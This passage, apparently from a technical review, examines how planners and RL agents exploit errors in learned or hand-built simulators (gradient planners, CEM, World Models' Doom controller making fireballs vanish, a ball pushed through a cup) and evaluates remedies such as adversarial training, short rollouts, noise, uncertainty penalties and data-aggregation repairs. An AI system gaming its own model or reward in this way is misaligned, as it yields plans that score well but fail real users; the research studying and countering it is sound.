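The claim about efficient optimizers applies to any planning method, because a planner that raises the predicted return further has more opportunity to gain from errors. The other explanation applies only to planners that use gradients. A model can predict returns accurately and still get their slopes wrong, because small errors that alternate between positive and negative over short distances hardly change the predicted return but can reverse its slope.

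For example, suppose a plan has 180 numbers, as on HalfCheetah. As each number changes, the predicted return oscillates 0.01 above and below the true return, completing a cycle every 0.01 units. The slope of this error reaches 2π, or about 6.3, which can easily exceed the true slope. Gradient ascent with small steps then stops near the closest crest in every dimension, and the 180 crests together add a false gain of about 1.8 to the predicted return.

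In a random plan, the crests and troughs mostly cancel. Their total has a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the largest false gain among 300 random plans is only about 0.3. A false gain of 1.8 is 19 standard deviations out, so the base rate of such plans is practically zero. CEM can exploit the crests only after its sampling distribution has narrowed to about the width of a ripple.

A Cartpole plan has 25 numbers, so the false gain would be 0.25 for gradient ascent and about 0.1 for the best of 300 random samples. Gradient ascent's false gain grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while random sampling's grows only with the square root of that number. This fits the difference between the two robots, though nobody has shown that their models had such ripples.

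### Getting stuck without any model error

Rough slopes can also make a planner fail without any exploitation. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' toy environment, stiff obstacles stopped gradient ascent even though the planner used the true dynamics, which made its predicted and true returns the same. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a gradient planner exploited errors.

The remedy was to mix gradient steps into CEM. In each round, the hybrid takes one gradient step on each of its 20 plans, refits the sampling distribution to the best four, and replaces the other 16 with new samples. The new samples helped the hybrid find ways around the obstacles, and the gradient steps helped in the high-dimensional spaces where CEM alone did poorly.

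Bharadhwaj and colleagues also put the hybrid into an agent that plans with a model learned from images. It earned significantly more than CEM on Pendulum and HalfCheetah (p = 0.004 and 0.019). On four other tasks, the differences were not significant (p between 0.10 and 0.31). Each comparison used three random seeds. If gradient steps always led a planner deeper into model error, the hybrid should have done worse than CEM, but it did not do significantly worse on any of the six tasks. However, the hybrid takes only one gradient step a round, which makes this a mild test, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues left the effect of model errors to future work.

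*Dream-MPC* provides more direct evidence that learned models make planning gradients noisier. It compares gradients on a pendulum task under the true dynamics and under a learned model. With the true dynamics, the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio stayed stable as plans grew longer. With the learned model, the gradients varied much more, and for a plain gradient planner the ratio fell sharply beyond ten steps. The comparison covers only one simple task and doesn't show how many bad plans the noise caused.

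### Training a smoother model

Agrawal and colleagues found a gap between predicted and actual progress when they planned with gradients in PointMaze, a simulated maze. The gap stayed near zero when they planned with CEM instead. They suspected two causes, missing data and unreliable slopes, and devised a way of fine-tuning the model to address each.

*Online world modelling* collects the missing data. It takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory, plans a route between them by gradient descent on the predicted distance, and executes the plan in the true environment. The model then trains on the resulting trajectory.

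*Adversarial world modelling* addresses the slopes and needs no simulator. For each recorded latent state z, action a and next state z′, it looks for the small changes that most increase the prediction error, then trains the model f to reduce that error:

minimize over f the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

where limits on δ_z and δ_a keep the changes small. To save time, it estimates the worst changes with a single step that uses only the sign of each slope. The target remains z′, even though a changed action would really lead somewhere slightly different. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes, and in a test on Wall, overly large changes to the latent state harmed planning.

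The table gives the percentage of problems solved with replanning, using DINO-WM as the original model. The gradient planner used Adam.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training also let gradient planning match CEM at arranging a rope and nearly match it at pushing small particles. Gradient planning took roughly a tenth of CEM's computing time.

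The last two columns use different models, so part of the apparent lead over CEM may come from the better model. An earlier version of the paper ran both planners on the adversarially trained model, which is smoother, and they did about equally well. CEM solved 92%, 98% and 94% of the problems on PushT, PointMaze and Wall, and Adam solved 92%, 94% and 94%.

The researchers plotted the predicted distance to the goal over a two-dimensional slice of the space of plans to see how the slopes had changed. Adversarial training removed many false low points and widened the basin around the best plan. It also narrowed the gap between predicted and actual progress. Online training did neither, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause.

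This is the best evidence for the slopes explanation, but it doesn't rule out missing data. Online training did help on PointMaze, where it used only 500 trajectories while adversarial training used all 2,000. Adversarial training also shows the model inputs that are missing from the recorded trajectories, so it improves coverage as well as smoothness. The Wall result is harder to explain by missing data, because both methods used every recorded trajectory and online training still left success at 80%.

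### Evidence against a general rule

Gradient planning doesn't always produce a large gap between predicted and true returns. *Dream-MPC* found quite small gaps on Acrobot Swingup, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum, over three seeds with ten test episodes each. *Dream-MPC* suggests that short plans and replanning may have kept the planner from exploiting errors.

The search was also very weak. At each decision, the planner takes five candidate plans based on a learned policy and improves each with one gradient step. That requires 75 evaluations of the model, compared with 120,000 for the CEM planner in the same set of experiments. Under the claim about strong optimizers, a search this weak should produce a small gap. The agent also averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 on this task. No corresponding gap is available for a sampling planner.

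*Dream-MPC* also compared a plain gradient planner with CEM when each used 120,000 evaluations per decision. CEM scored higher on the cheetah running task, 535 to 438, while the gradient planner scored higher on the walker running task, 382 to 228. Both scored near zero on the other two tasks. With three seeds per task, these results don't show a consistent advantage for either planner.

Gradient planning can even do better than sampling when actions have many dimensions. Agrawal and colleagues planned human body movements with 48 numbers per action, using a model trained on motion-capture recordings. Over the longest plans, gradient planning ended closer to the target pose than CEM did, even without adversarial training. More dimensions meant more false gain for gradient ascent in the ripple example, but they also make real improvements harder to find by sampling.

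Sampling planners can also exploit a model heavily, as the high adversarial rates of CEM and MPPI on Wall showed. CEM's rate on PointMaze was zero with the same kind of model, so the near-zero gap that Agrawal and colleagues measured there may be due more to PointMaze than to CEM. With replanning on Wall, their gradient planner solved 80% of problems and CEM solved 82%.

### Comparing planners at equal predicted gain

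The comparisons above either gave the planners equal numbers of model evaluations or ran each with its usual settings. Neither approach separates the effect of search strength from that of gradient quality, because the planners can finish with very different predicted returns. A better test would compare the planners' true returns after their predicted returns have risen by the same amount.

Suppose CEM's final plan has a predicted gain of 10 over the starting plan and a true gain of 8, while Adam's has a predicted gain of 30 and a true gain of 2. A fairer comparison uses Adam's plan from when its predicted gain was also 10. If that plan had a true gain of 8, Adam had exploited errors no more than CEM, and its final plan was worse because it kept optimizing. Stopping it sooner would solve the problem. If the true gain was only 4, Adam had already exploited errors that CEM avoided, and a smoother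 model should help.

A fair test would start CEM and Adam from the same plan and give them the same model, trained on data that neither planner collected. After every CEM round and every Adam step, researchers would execute the current plan without replanning and record its predicted and true gains. They would then plot true gain against predicted gain for each planner. If only optimization strength matters, the two curves should coincide over the range of predicted gains that both planners reach. If rough gradients add to the harm, Adam's curve should lie below CEM's, and adversarial training should bring the curves closer together.

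The test would have to compare the same problems at each level of predicted gain, because a planner that gets stuck early would otherwise drop out of the later comparisons. A hundred gradient steps on each of Tian and colleagues' 148 Wall problems would need only 14,800 executions, or about a minute at the speed Jia and colleagues reached on PushT.

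## Can replanning, short rollouts, noise or uncertainty estimates contain it?

Engineers who plan with a simulator they know is faulty commonly replan often, keep rollouts short, add noise, or penalize plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Replanning limits the damage from each faulty plan but doesn't lower the base rate or the amplification factor. Short rollouts lower the base rate because a short plan has fewer chances to enter a bug region. Noise and uncertainty penalties can lower the amplification factor by removing a bug's score advantage, but noise does this only for narrow bugs, and penalties only for bugs that the uncertainty estimate detects.

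### Replanning many times a second

Lutter and colleagues replanned every hundredth of a second on four of their tasks and every fiftieth of a second on the humanoid. The predicted reward was rarely too high when they planned with the original physics engine, but it often was with the learned networks, especially on tasks where two moving bodies touch. On those four tasks, the robots still earned only slightly less with the networks than with the engine. Frequent replanning is a likely reason, since each plan controlled the robot only briefly, but the networks were also fairly accurate on these tasks. On the humanoid, the predicted reward was too high at nearly every time step, and the robot failed with every type of model they tried.

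Replanning fails when every search exploits the same model error. Suppose a robot can put a parcel on a shelf for 1 point or take it through a door for 2. The door is locked, but the model predicts that each push opens it by 18 degrees, so five pushes would open it fully. The robot pushes once and observes that the door hasn't moved. The next search starts from the correct state, a closed door, but the model still predicts that five pushes will open it, so the robot keeps pushing and never delivers the parcel.

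Frequent replanning can also strengthen the search. Lutter and colleagues ran only one round of CEM per search, with 200 to 500 samples. In the ball-and-cup task, they planned 0.75 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.01 seconds. If each search starts from the previous plan, the last action in a plan goes through about 75 rounds of CEM before the robot executes it.

Starting each search afresh avoids this build-up, and stopping it early further limits the search effort. Early stopping may explain much of CEM's success with replanning in Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall.

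### Short rollouts from real states

Cutting the jumping robot's plan from 50 hops to five lowers the base rate from 4.9% to 0.5%. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) took a similar precaution in *When to Trust Your Model* for agents that train in a learned model. Their method, MBPO, starts each rollout from a real state the agent has visited and follows the current policy for k simulated steps. Earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of an episode, so training for a long task required long rollouts.

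Their analysis shows when an extra simulated step is worth its risk. As in the bound given earlier, p measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data. Let m′ be the model's average error on the states that the new policy visits. With rewards of at most 1, the true return falls short of the return estimated from these rollouts by no more than

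(2/(1 − γ)) · [pγ^k/(1 − γ) + k·m′]

The first term reflects the fact that the rollouts start from the old policy's states, and it shrinks as they get longer. The second reflects model error, and it grows. Going from k steps to k + 1 subtracts pγ^k inside the brackets and adds m′, so the extra step improves the guarantee only while

pγ^k > m′

With γ at 0.99 and p at 5%, the best length is 23 steps if m′ is 4% and three steps if m′ is 4.9%. If m′ is 5% or more, the guarantee is strongest with no simulated steps.

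Engineers usually know only m, the model's error on the data they have, so Janner and colleagues' first version of the bound replaced m′ with its worst-case value, m + 2p. That is always greater than p, so taken literally, the bound implied that the model should never be used. The researchers then measured how the error of real networks grew as the policy moved away from the data. It grew more slowly for networks with more training data, which is their justification for using a few simulated steps.

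In experiments on Hopper, a one-legged robot, MBPO learned best when rollouts grew from one step to 15 during training. One-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate over that many steps, and 500 steps were too many for effective learning.

The researchers also tested directly for model exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment. The two returns were highly correlated. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. These underestimates are better evidence against exploitation than the correlation, because a model that doubled every return would also show a high correlation. Underestimates would be expected if the policies had gained little from the model's optimistic errors. But MBPO also uses an ensemble and keeps retraining it on data from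 the policy, so the experiment doesn't show that short rollouts alone were enough.

*Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) later objected that the analysis limits but can't eliminate the damage from over-exploiting the model. MBPO also failed on several of the DeepMind tasks that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested, despite its short rollouts.

Short rollouts don't help if the bug region is one step away from a real state. The bug was always this close in Borderworld, Jafferjee and colleagues' grid with a false way into the border. Dyna failed there, and Janner and colleagues describe it as a special case of their scheme with one-step rollouts. Shortening rollouts lowers the base rate by excluding more distant bugs, but the policy can still learn to enter a nearby bug every time.

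Stopping early also causes the problem that Sims and colleagues identified, because the agent must rely on a value function for everything after the rollout. Newer methods therefore try to adjust the rollout length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. Ni and colleagues use a threshold on uncertainty for the same purpose.

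### Noise that blurs a bug

Noise lowers the amplification factor if it makes a bug too unreliable to be worth exploiting. Suppose engineers add a random error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees to the jumping robot's knee angle each time they simulate a jump. A plan that aims for the middle of the faulty band now hits it in only 3.6% of jumps. Those jumps reach three metres and the rest reach 20 centimetres, for an average of 30 centimetres. The best real plan, a bend of 105 degrees, averages almost 40 centimetres, so the plan that exploits the bug no longer scores highest.

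This works only if the average covers many jumps. With ten simulated jumps per plan, a plan aimed at the band has a 31% chance of at least one launch, and a single launch raises its average to 48 centimetres. With 100 jumps, its chance of averaging more than 40 centimetres falls to about 3%, but a search that tries many such plans can still find one that does. Ranking plans by their median jump would be safer, because half of a plan's jumps would have to be launches to distort its median. Neither method helps if the faulty band is 20 degrees wide, because jumps aimed at its middle would almost always stay inside it.

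In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how noise in a simulator affects whether evolved controllers behave the same way on a real robot. They simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, setting the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real machine. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times without noise, five times with the noise measured on the robot, and five times with double that amount. They then ran the evolved networks on the real robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

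The match depended on the amount of noise and was very good when the noise was realistic. The evidence is limited because the marking was subjective, each setting had only five runs, and the Khepera is much easier to simulate than most robots, as Jakobi and colleagues point out. Noise may have improved the match by blurring the simulator's faults, as they had suggested it might, or by making the simulation more like the real robot.

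Gomez and Miikkulainen tested noise on the task of balancing two poles at once, where small errors quickly lead to failure. Adding suitable noise during evolution made the controllers significantly better at coping with a different version of the system, which was also simulated.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, explains more exactly what noise should do. Some parts of a simulation represent real interactions, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. Others, which he calls *implementation aspects*, exist only because the program needs some value to fill a gap, and a controller that relies on them will probably fail on the real robot. Jakobi's hypothesis is that a simulation can be very inaccurate as long as controllers that rely on these aspects can't score well reliably. He tested it with two robots, and the controllers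 that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly in reality.

An engineer can randomize the arbitrary parts of a simulator only if they know which parts those are. They could make an invented sensor value vary at random, but wouldn't think to do the same for a collision routine that appears correct.

Noise can also help during training. Lutter and colleagues added it to the networks' inputs to teach them to return from slightly impossible states to possible ones. In the ball-and-cup task, an ensemble of networks that predict a range of outcomes failed without this noise and earned a high reward with it. Too much noise sharply lowered the reward. Networks that predict a single outcome didn't need the added noise. Agrawal and colleagues' adversarial training (2025) develops the same idea, using the most harmful small changes instead of random ones.

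### A learned game in which monsters stopped firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known use of noise against model exploitation. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then evolved a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned game.

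In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in a certain way. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber blame the failure mostly on missing data, since such a policy usually visits states far from the training data. They add that the controller's input included the second network's internal state, which made it easier to find actions that manipulated the predictions.

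Their remedy was to adjust the randomness in the second network's predictions. The network outputs several possible next frames with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness, with higher temperatures making unlikely outcomes more common. The table gives the average scores of controllers evolved at five temperatures, with 100 episodes of the real game for each.

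| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers from the two lowest temperatures did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210, so they had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the learned one and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

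At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, because the network could not switch to the outcomes in which a fireball forms. Almost every policy survived to the end, so dodging gave controllers no selective advantage. The base rate was close to 100% and the amplification factor close to 1, so this failure is not an example of a search finding a rare bug. The vanishing fireballs of the early experiments fit the selection view better, because they required particular movements.

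Raising the temperature therefore probably restored the fireballs, which lowered the base rate, and made any remaining trick less reliable, which would lower the amplification factor. The scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

Ha and Schmidhuber warn that too high a temperature makes the learned game too hard for the agent to learn anything. Scores in the learned game fall with every increase in temperature, so an engineer has to test controllers in the real game to find the best temperature.

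### From Gaussian processes to penalties

The fourth safeguard uses a model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. An early example is PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011). It learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions become less certain farther from the data, and accounts for that uncertainty when training a controller. Ha and Schmidhuber mention swinging up a pendulum and riding a unicycle among its tasks. They think the uncertainty estimates reduce model exploitation but don't fully solve it, and that Gaussian processes require too much computation for large amounts of complex data such as images.

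Two methods from 2018 use ensembles of neural networks instead. ME-TRPO, by Kurutach and colleagues, trains a policy on rollouts from an ensemble. PETS, by Chua and colleagues, plans with CEM and scores each plan by its average reward across the ensemble, so one network's overoptimistic predictions have less influence.

Averaging several models' predictions weakens a bug but may not remove its advantage. Suppose five networks predict how high the robot will jump from a knee angle of 150.1 degrees. One predicts three metres, and the other four correctly predict 20 centimetres. The average is 76 centimetres, which is still higher than the best real jump of 40 centimetres.

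MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, go further and penalize uncertainty itself. The details vary, but a typical version gives a plan the score

Σ [r(s, a) − α·u(s, a)]

where the sum runs over the plan's steps, r is the predicted reward, u is the variance of the ensemble's predictions and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the knee example, the variance of the five predicted heights is about 1.57 square metres. With α at 1, the faulty plan's score falls from 0.76 to −0.81, well below the 0.4 of an honest plan on which the networks agree. The bug region is as large as before, but the search now avoids it. Boney and colleagues' denoising penalty has the same effect, except that it measures how unfamiliar a plan is.

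Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *COPlanner* that an uncertainty penalty on the current step can come too late, because an action that looks safe now may lead to states where every prediction is uncertain. Their method draws several possible actions from the policy, simulates several further steps after each one, and subtracts the uncertainty accumulated along the way. Combined with existing agents, it raised average performance by 16.9% on DeepMind control tasks, 32.8% on Gym tasks and 9.6% on DeepMind tasks with camera images. The method also sends the agent into uncertain regions when collecting real data, which improves the model, so these gains don't come from the penalty alone.

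The offline results that made penalties popular are also less clear than they once seemed, because penalties may help partly by avoiding the untrained values that Sims and colleagues identified.

### When every network makes the same mistake

An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. If all five networks wrongly predict a three-metre jump, the variance is zero and the penalty has no effect. This can easily happen, because the networks usually learn from the same data, including any wrong labels in it. In Lutter and colleagues' ensembles, the members differed only in their random starting weights and in how the training data were divided into batches.

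Collecting more data of the same kind can make such an error harder to detect. Suppose wrong labels make every network overestimate a distance by 1 metre, and each network also has its own random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The ensemble's disagreement reflects only the random errors. More data shrinks them, so the networks agree more closely, but the 1-metre error stays the same.

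Adding networks doesn't solve the problem either. If the networks share half of their error variance, averaging five of them reduces the typical error to 77% of a single network's, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 71%. With fully independent errors, the figures would be 45% and zero.

The results from Lutter and colleagues are consistent with shared errors. In the ball-and-cup task, an ensemble of networks that each predict a single outcome earned twice as much reward as one such network. On the other tasks, ensembling these networks raised the reward by at most 20%. Adding members beyond five helped very little on any task, though most rewards were already close to those from planning with the true engine, which left little room for improvement.

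The ensemble also didn't stop the planner from trying to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent model exploitation, and that exploitation is most likely where motion changes abruptly, as in a collision. They don't report how much the networks disagreed about these plans. Their planner averaged rewards across the ensemble without penalizing disagreement, so a penalty might have caught some of the plans.

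Tian and colleagues' results from Wall are more direct evidence that shared errors limit how much a disagreement penalty can help, because the errors there were known to come from wrong labels. The penalty helped, but less than their round-trip check.

A penalty that catches most of a bug region may only delay the problem. Suppose the region covers one plan in 1,000 and the networks disagree on 99% of it. The penalty lowers the amplification factor for that 99%, but selection still favours the remaining one plan in 100,000. For a strong search, this is much like making the bug region 100 times smaller. If each round keeps the top tenth of plans and all offspring of faulty plans stay faulty, the faulty plans take over only two rounds later.

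Copies of a hand-built simulator all make the same prediction, so comparing them can't reveal an error. Engineers can create some disagreement by running a plan with shorter time steps or in a different physics engine. Shorter steps would probably have exposed Karl Sims's twitching swimmers, because their extra energy came from the length of the step. The old and new versions of PhysX give different results for many of the false collisions with thin basket walls. But two simulators that share a wrong assumption will still produce the same error.

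### Scaling rewards by a hallucination score

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to detect bad predictions. The method uses reinforcement learning inside a video model to improve a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The video model generates eight frames at a time in response to the robot's actions, and a reward network estimates from those frames whether the task is succeeding.

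To train their detector, the researchers had the video model predict the results of recorded actions and compared its frames with the real ones. They combined similarity of content, depth and motion with a measure of image quality into a single hallucination score, H, between 0 and 1. The detector learns to estimate this score without seeing the real frames. During training, the policy receives

(1 − αH) × R

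in place of the original reward R. With α at 0.3, the main setting, even the worst hallucination loses only 30% of its reward.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a test of 50 clips, 18 of which human judges had marked as hallucinated. Image quality alone reached 0.31, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture didn't indicate a correct prediction. The test doesn't show how well the detector works on clips that optimization has favoured. The detectors in Tian and colleagues' study did little better than chance on plans that a search had selected.

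Chen and colleagues tested the policy on three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table shows its success rates in per cent before training in the video model and after 200 training steps, without and with the hallucination score.

| Tasks | Before training | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
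| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

About 12 points of the 15-point average gain came from training in the video model, and three came from the score. At this setting, the score slightly lowered success on the Goal tasks, but with α at 1, success rose to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tasks need a stronger penalty because their rollouts accumulate more severe hallucinations. The best α therefore depends on the task, and finding it requires tests outside the learned model, as with Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature.

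The training method may also weaken the penalty, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of a group's eight rollouts fail with a reward of 0 and the eighth appears to succeed only because of a hallucination. Lowering the eighth rollout's reward from 1 to 0.7 shrinks the average and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the false success still gets the same credit, 2.47 standard deviations above the average. If another rollout in the group really succeeds, the penalty helps, because the real success then gets more credit than the false one. The penalty is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where real successes are rare.

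Chen and colleagues also tried the policies on a physical robot, giving each policy 20 attempts at each of two tasks. With the hallucination score, the robot put a tissue in a box 17 times and headphones on a stand 15 times. The policy from WoVR, an earlier method without the score, succeeded 16 and 13 times. A difference of three successes in 40 attempts could easily be due to chance.

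## Does repairing the simulator where the search exploits it work?

Engineers can repair the simulator by executing the plan a search returns, finding where the prediction was wrong, correcting the simulator there and searching again. Replanning, short rollouts and uncertainty penalties leave the bug in place. In several experiments, such repairs led to better plans, and under certain conditions the process has been proven to eventually produce a good policy. But the search may keep returning faulty plans through many repairs, and most repairs need real-world trials.

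The search's concentration on bugs helps engineers repair the simulator. To discover an error, they have to compare a prediction with a real outcome. If a bug region has a base rate of 0.1%, they need 1,000 real trials of uniformly drawn plans, on average, to hit it once, but only two if half the plans a search proposes fall in that region. The number of real trials falls by the amplification factor, here 500, and the search itself runs in the simulator, where trials are easier to run.

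However, a search finds only optimistic errors. If the simulator underrates a good plan, the search won't propose it, so no trial will expose the mistake.

### The theory of data aggregation

Control engineers would commonly fit a model, test the resulting controller, and collect more data if it performed badly. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee.

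The alternative, which Ross and Bagnell call Batch, collects all the data from one fixed exploration distribution before any planning. Let M(π) be the largest density ratio between the states and actions that policy π visits and those in the exploration data. Let e be the model's average error on those data, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and the planner finds the model's best policy π, then π costs more than any other policy π′ by at most

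½ [M(π) + M(π′)] · γe/(1 − γ)²

No method can avoid M(π′), because engineers can't expect to match a policy that spends its time in places they have hardly explored. The drawback of Batch is M(π), because nobody knows π when collecting the data, and the planner may favour places the data rarely cover.

Suppose the model is completely wrong in a bug region that makes up 0.1% of the exploration data, and correct elsewhere. Completely wrong predictions have an error of 2, so e is 0.002. If the planner's policy spends half its time in the region, M(π) is at least 500. With γ at 0.9, the limit is at least 45, although no policy's cost can exceed 10.

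Ross and Bagnell's loop, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Start with an initial model and plan a policy with it.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system, half from the exploration distribution and half by running the current policy.
3. Add them to all the earlier data and refit the model.
4. Plan a new policy with the new model, and return to step 2.

After N rounds, the engineers keep the policy that performed best. In the example, a quarter of the first new batch comes from the bug region, so the old model's average error on that batch is about 0.5 instead of 0.002. Correcting the region would therefore greatly reduce the error that refitting minimizes.

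The factor M(π) disappears from the guarantee because half of each batch comes from the policy's own visits, so nothing can be more than twice as common under the policy as in the batch. The best policy in the sequence costs more than any other policy π′ by at most

q + M(π′) · γ(e\* + r)/(1 − γ)²

Here q is the average amount by which the planner falls short of π′ inside the models, and e\* is the lowest average error any single model of the chosen type achieves on all the data. The regret r is how much worse the sequence of models did, on average, than that single model. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

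The guarantee is therefore useful only if the exploration data cover what a good policy does, the planner is nearly optimal, the fitting method's regret goes to zero, and some model of the chosen type fits all the data well. If the first three conditions hold and the loop still fails, the engineers know they need a more flexible type of model. A failure of Batch doesn't show this, because its model can fit the training data well and still produce a bad policy.

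The condition on the planner is demanding. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that DAgger may perform poorly with a sub-optimal planner. In Jia and colleagues' PushT tests, CEM often missed plans that its own model scored higher than the ones it found. Planning again every round also takes a lot of computation. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) presents two later algorithms that plan less and have tighter guarantees.

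Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a helicopter that had to hover or fly a circular manoeuvre, using a simulator in place of the real helicopter. They tried three exploration distributions and averaged each result over 20 repetitions. DAgger beat Batch with all three, using the same amount of data. In each hovering test, Batch did well with only one of the three distributions. An older version of the loop, which used an expert's demonstrations only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled because it stopped exploring.

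### WoVR: one repair with an equal-data comparison

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy inside a video model. They first fitted the video model to 1,500 recordings of the original policy for each group of ten tasks. After improving the policy in that model, they recorded 1,000 more attempts with it, refined the model on them and continued training the policy.

On four groups of LIBERO tasks, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method, WMPO, reached 50.9% with the same number of recordings. But WoVR also has a more stable video model and starts some rollouts near the moments when the policy tends to fail. The table separates these parts on two of the four groups, with success rates in per cent.

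| Variant | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 improved, all rollouts from the start | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Full WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

Of the total 32.5-point gain, 25.8 points came without any repair. Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 of the improved policy added 6.7. Recording the improved policy instead of the original was therefore worth about five points, and starting some rollouts near likely failures was worth about three. The table does not show how much results varied between training runs, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

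The training curves are more direct evidence that the repair reduced exploitation. Before the repair, success in the video model kept rising while real success lagged behind. Afterwards, the two agreed more closely.

A single repair can go out of date as the policy changes. *ObsSpec* (2026) trained a language-model agent alongside a model that predicted the outputs of the agent's tools. A copy of that model frozen after 100 training steps was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the updated one at step 200, and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500. The predictions were used only to speed up the agent, so the experiment measures lost accuracy, not exploitation.

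### Repeated repairs on real robots

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a policy in a video model and refining the model on the new policy's real attempts. The video model also predicts whether the task has succeeded. Its training data include many near-successes, because existing video models often showed the robot succeeding when a small error would have made it fail.

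In the first round, the policy for pushing a cube into a dustpan exploited the model by moving in front of the cube. The researchers added recordings of this policy to the data, and the next policy was more precise. Success rates on the physical robot rose in both rounds:

| Task | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
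| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The second round added four successes in 30 trials on each of the two tasks. That total gain of eight in 60 trials could be due to chance (p is about 0.14). Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because each round restarted policy training from the original policy. But the second model had more data as well as better-targeted data, and the experiment has no equal-data comparison like WoVR's.

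Other recent systems use similar loops, but their main results don't isolate the effect of the repair. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raised a robot's success rate by 39.2 points and attributes 11.6 points to rollouts from the refined model. Rollouts from an unrefined model might have provided part of that 11.6-point gain. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the video model continually while the policy trains in it. Its robot beat the strongest alternative by 11 to 12 points on three physical tasks, but the method also rewinds the model to important decisions and tries other actions.

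### Repairs from human judgement

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to repair a model without new real trials. A person sees two possible transitions and chooses the more physically plausible one. Training then makes the model assign the chosen transition a higher probability. If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives transition A, its predicted chance that the person prefers A to B is

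1/(1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

and training raises this chance whenever the person did prefer A. The wording of the question matters. Someone who has to say which of two maze runs is better might choose one that passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner. That answer would reinforce the exploit.

RENEW allocates more questions to states where an ensemble's predictions differ. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. Learning a model from scratch took around a million answers to match 1,000 real transitions. At five seconds per answer, a million answers would take about 1,400 hours and 1,600 would take a little over two.

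These results are preliminary. A program that knew the true dynamics answered the questions in place of people, and the environments were small. The researchers measured prediction error and disagreement but didn't run a planner to check whether it still exploited the model. Since RENEW chooses its questions by disagreement, it would also tend to miss errors that the whole ensemble shares.

### Five bugs, repaired one at a time

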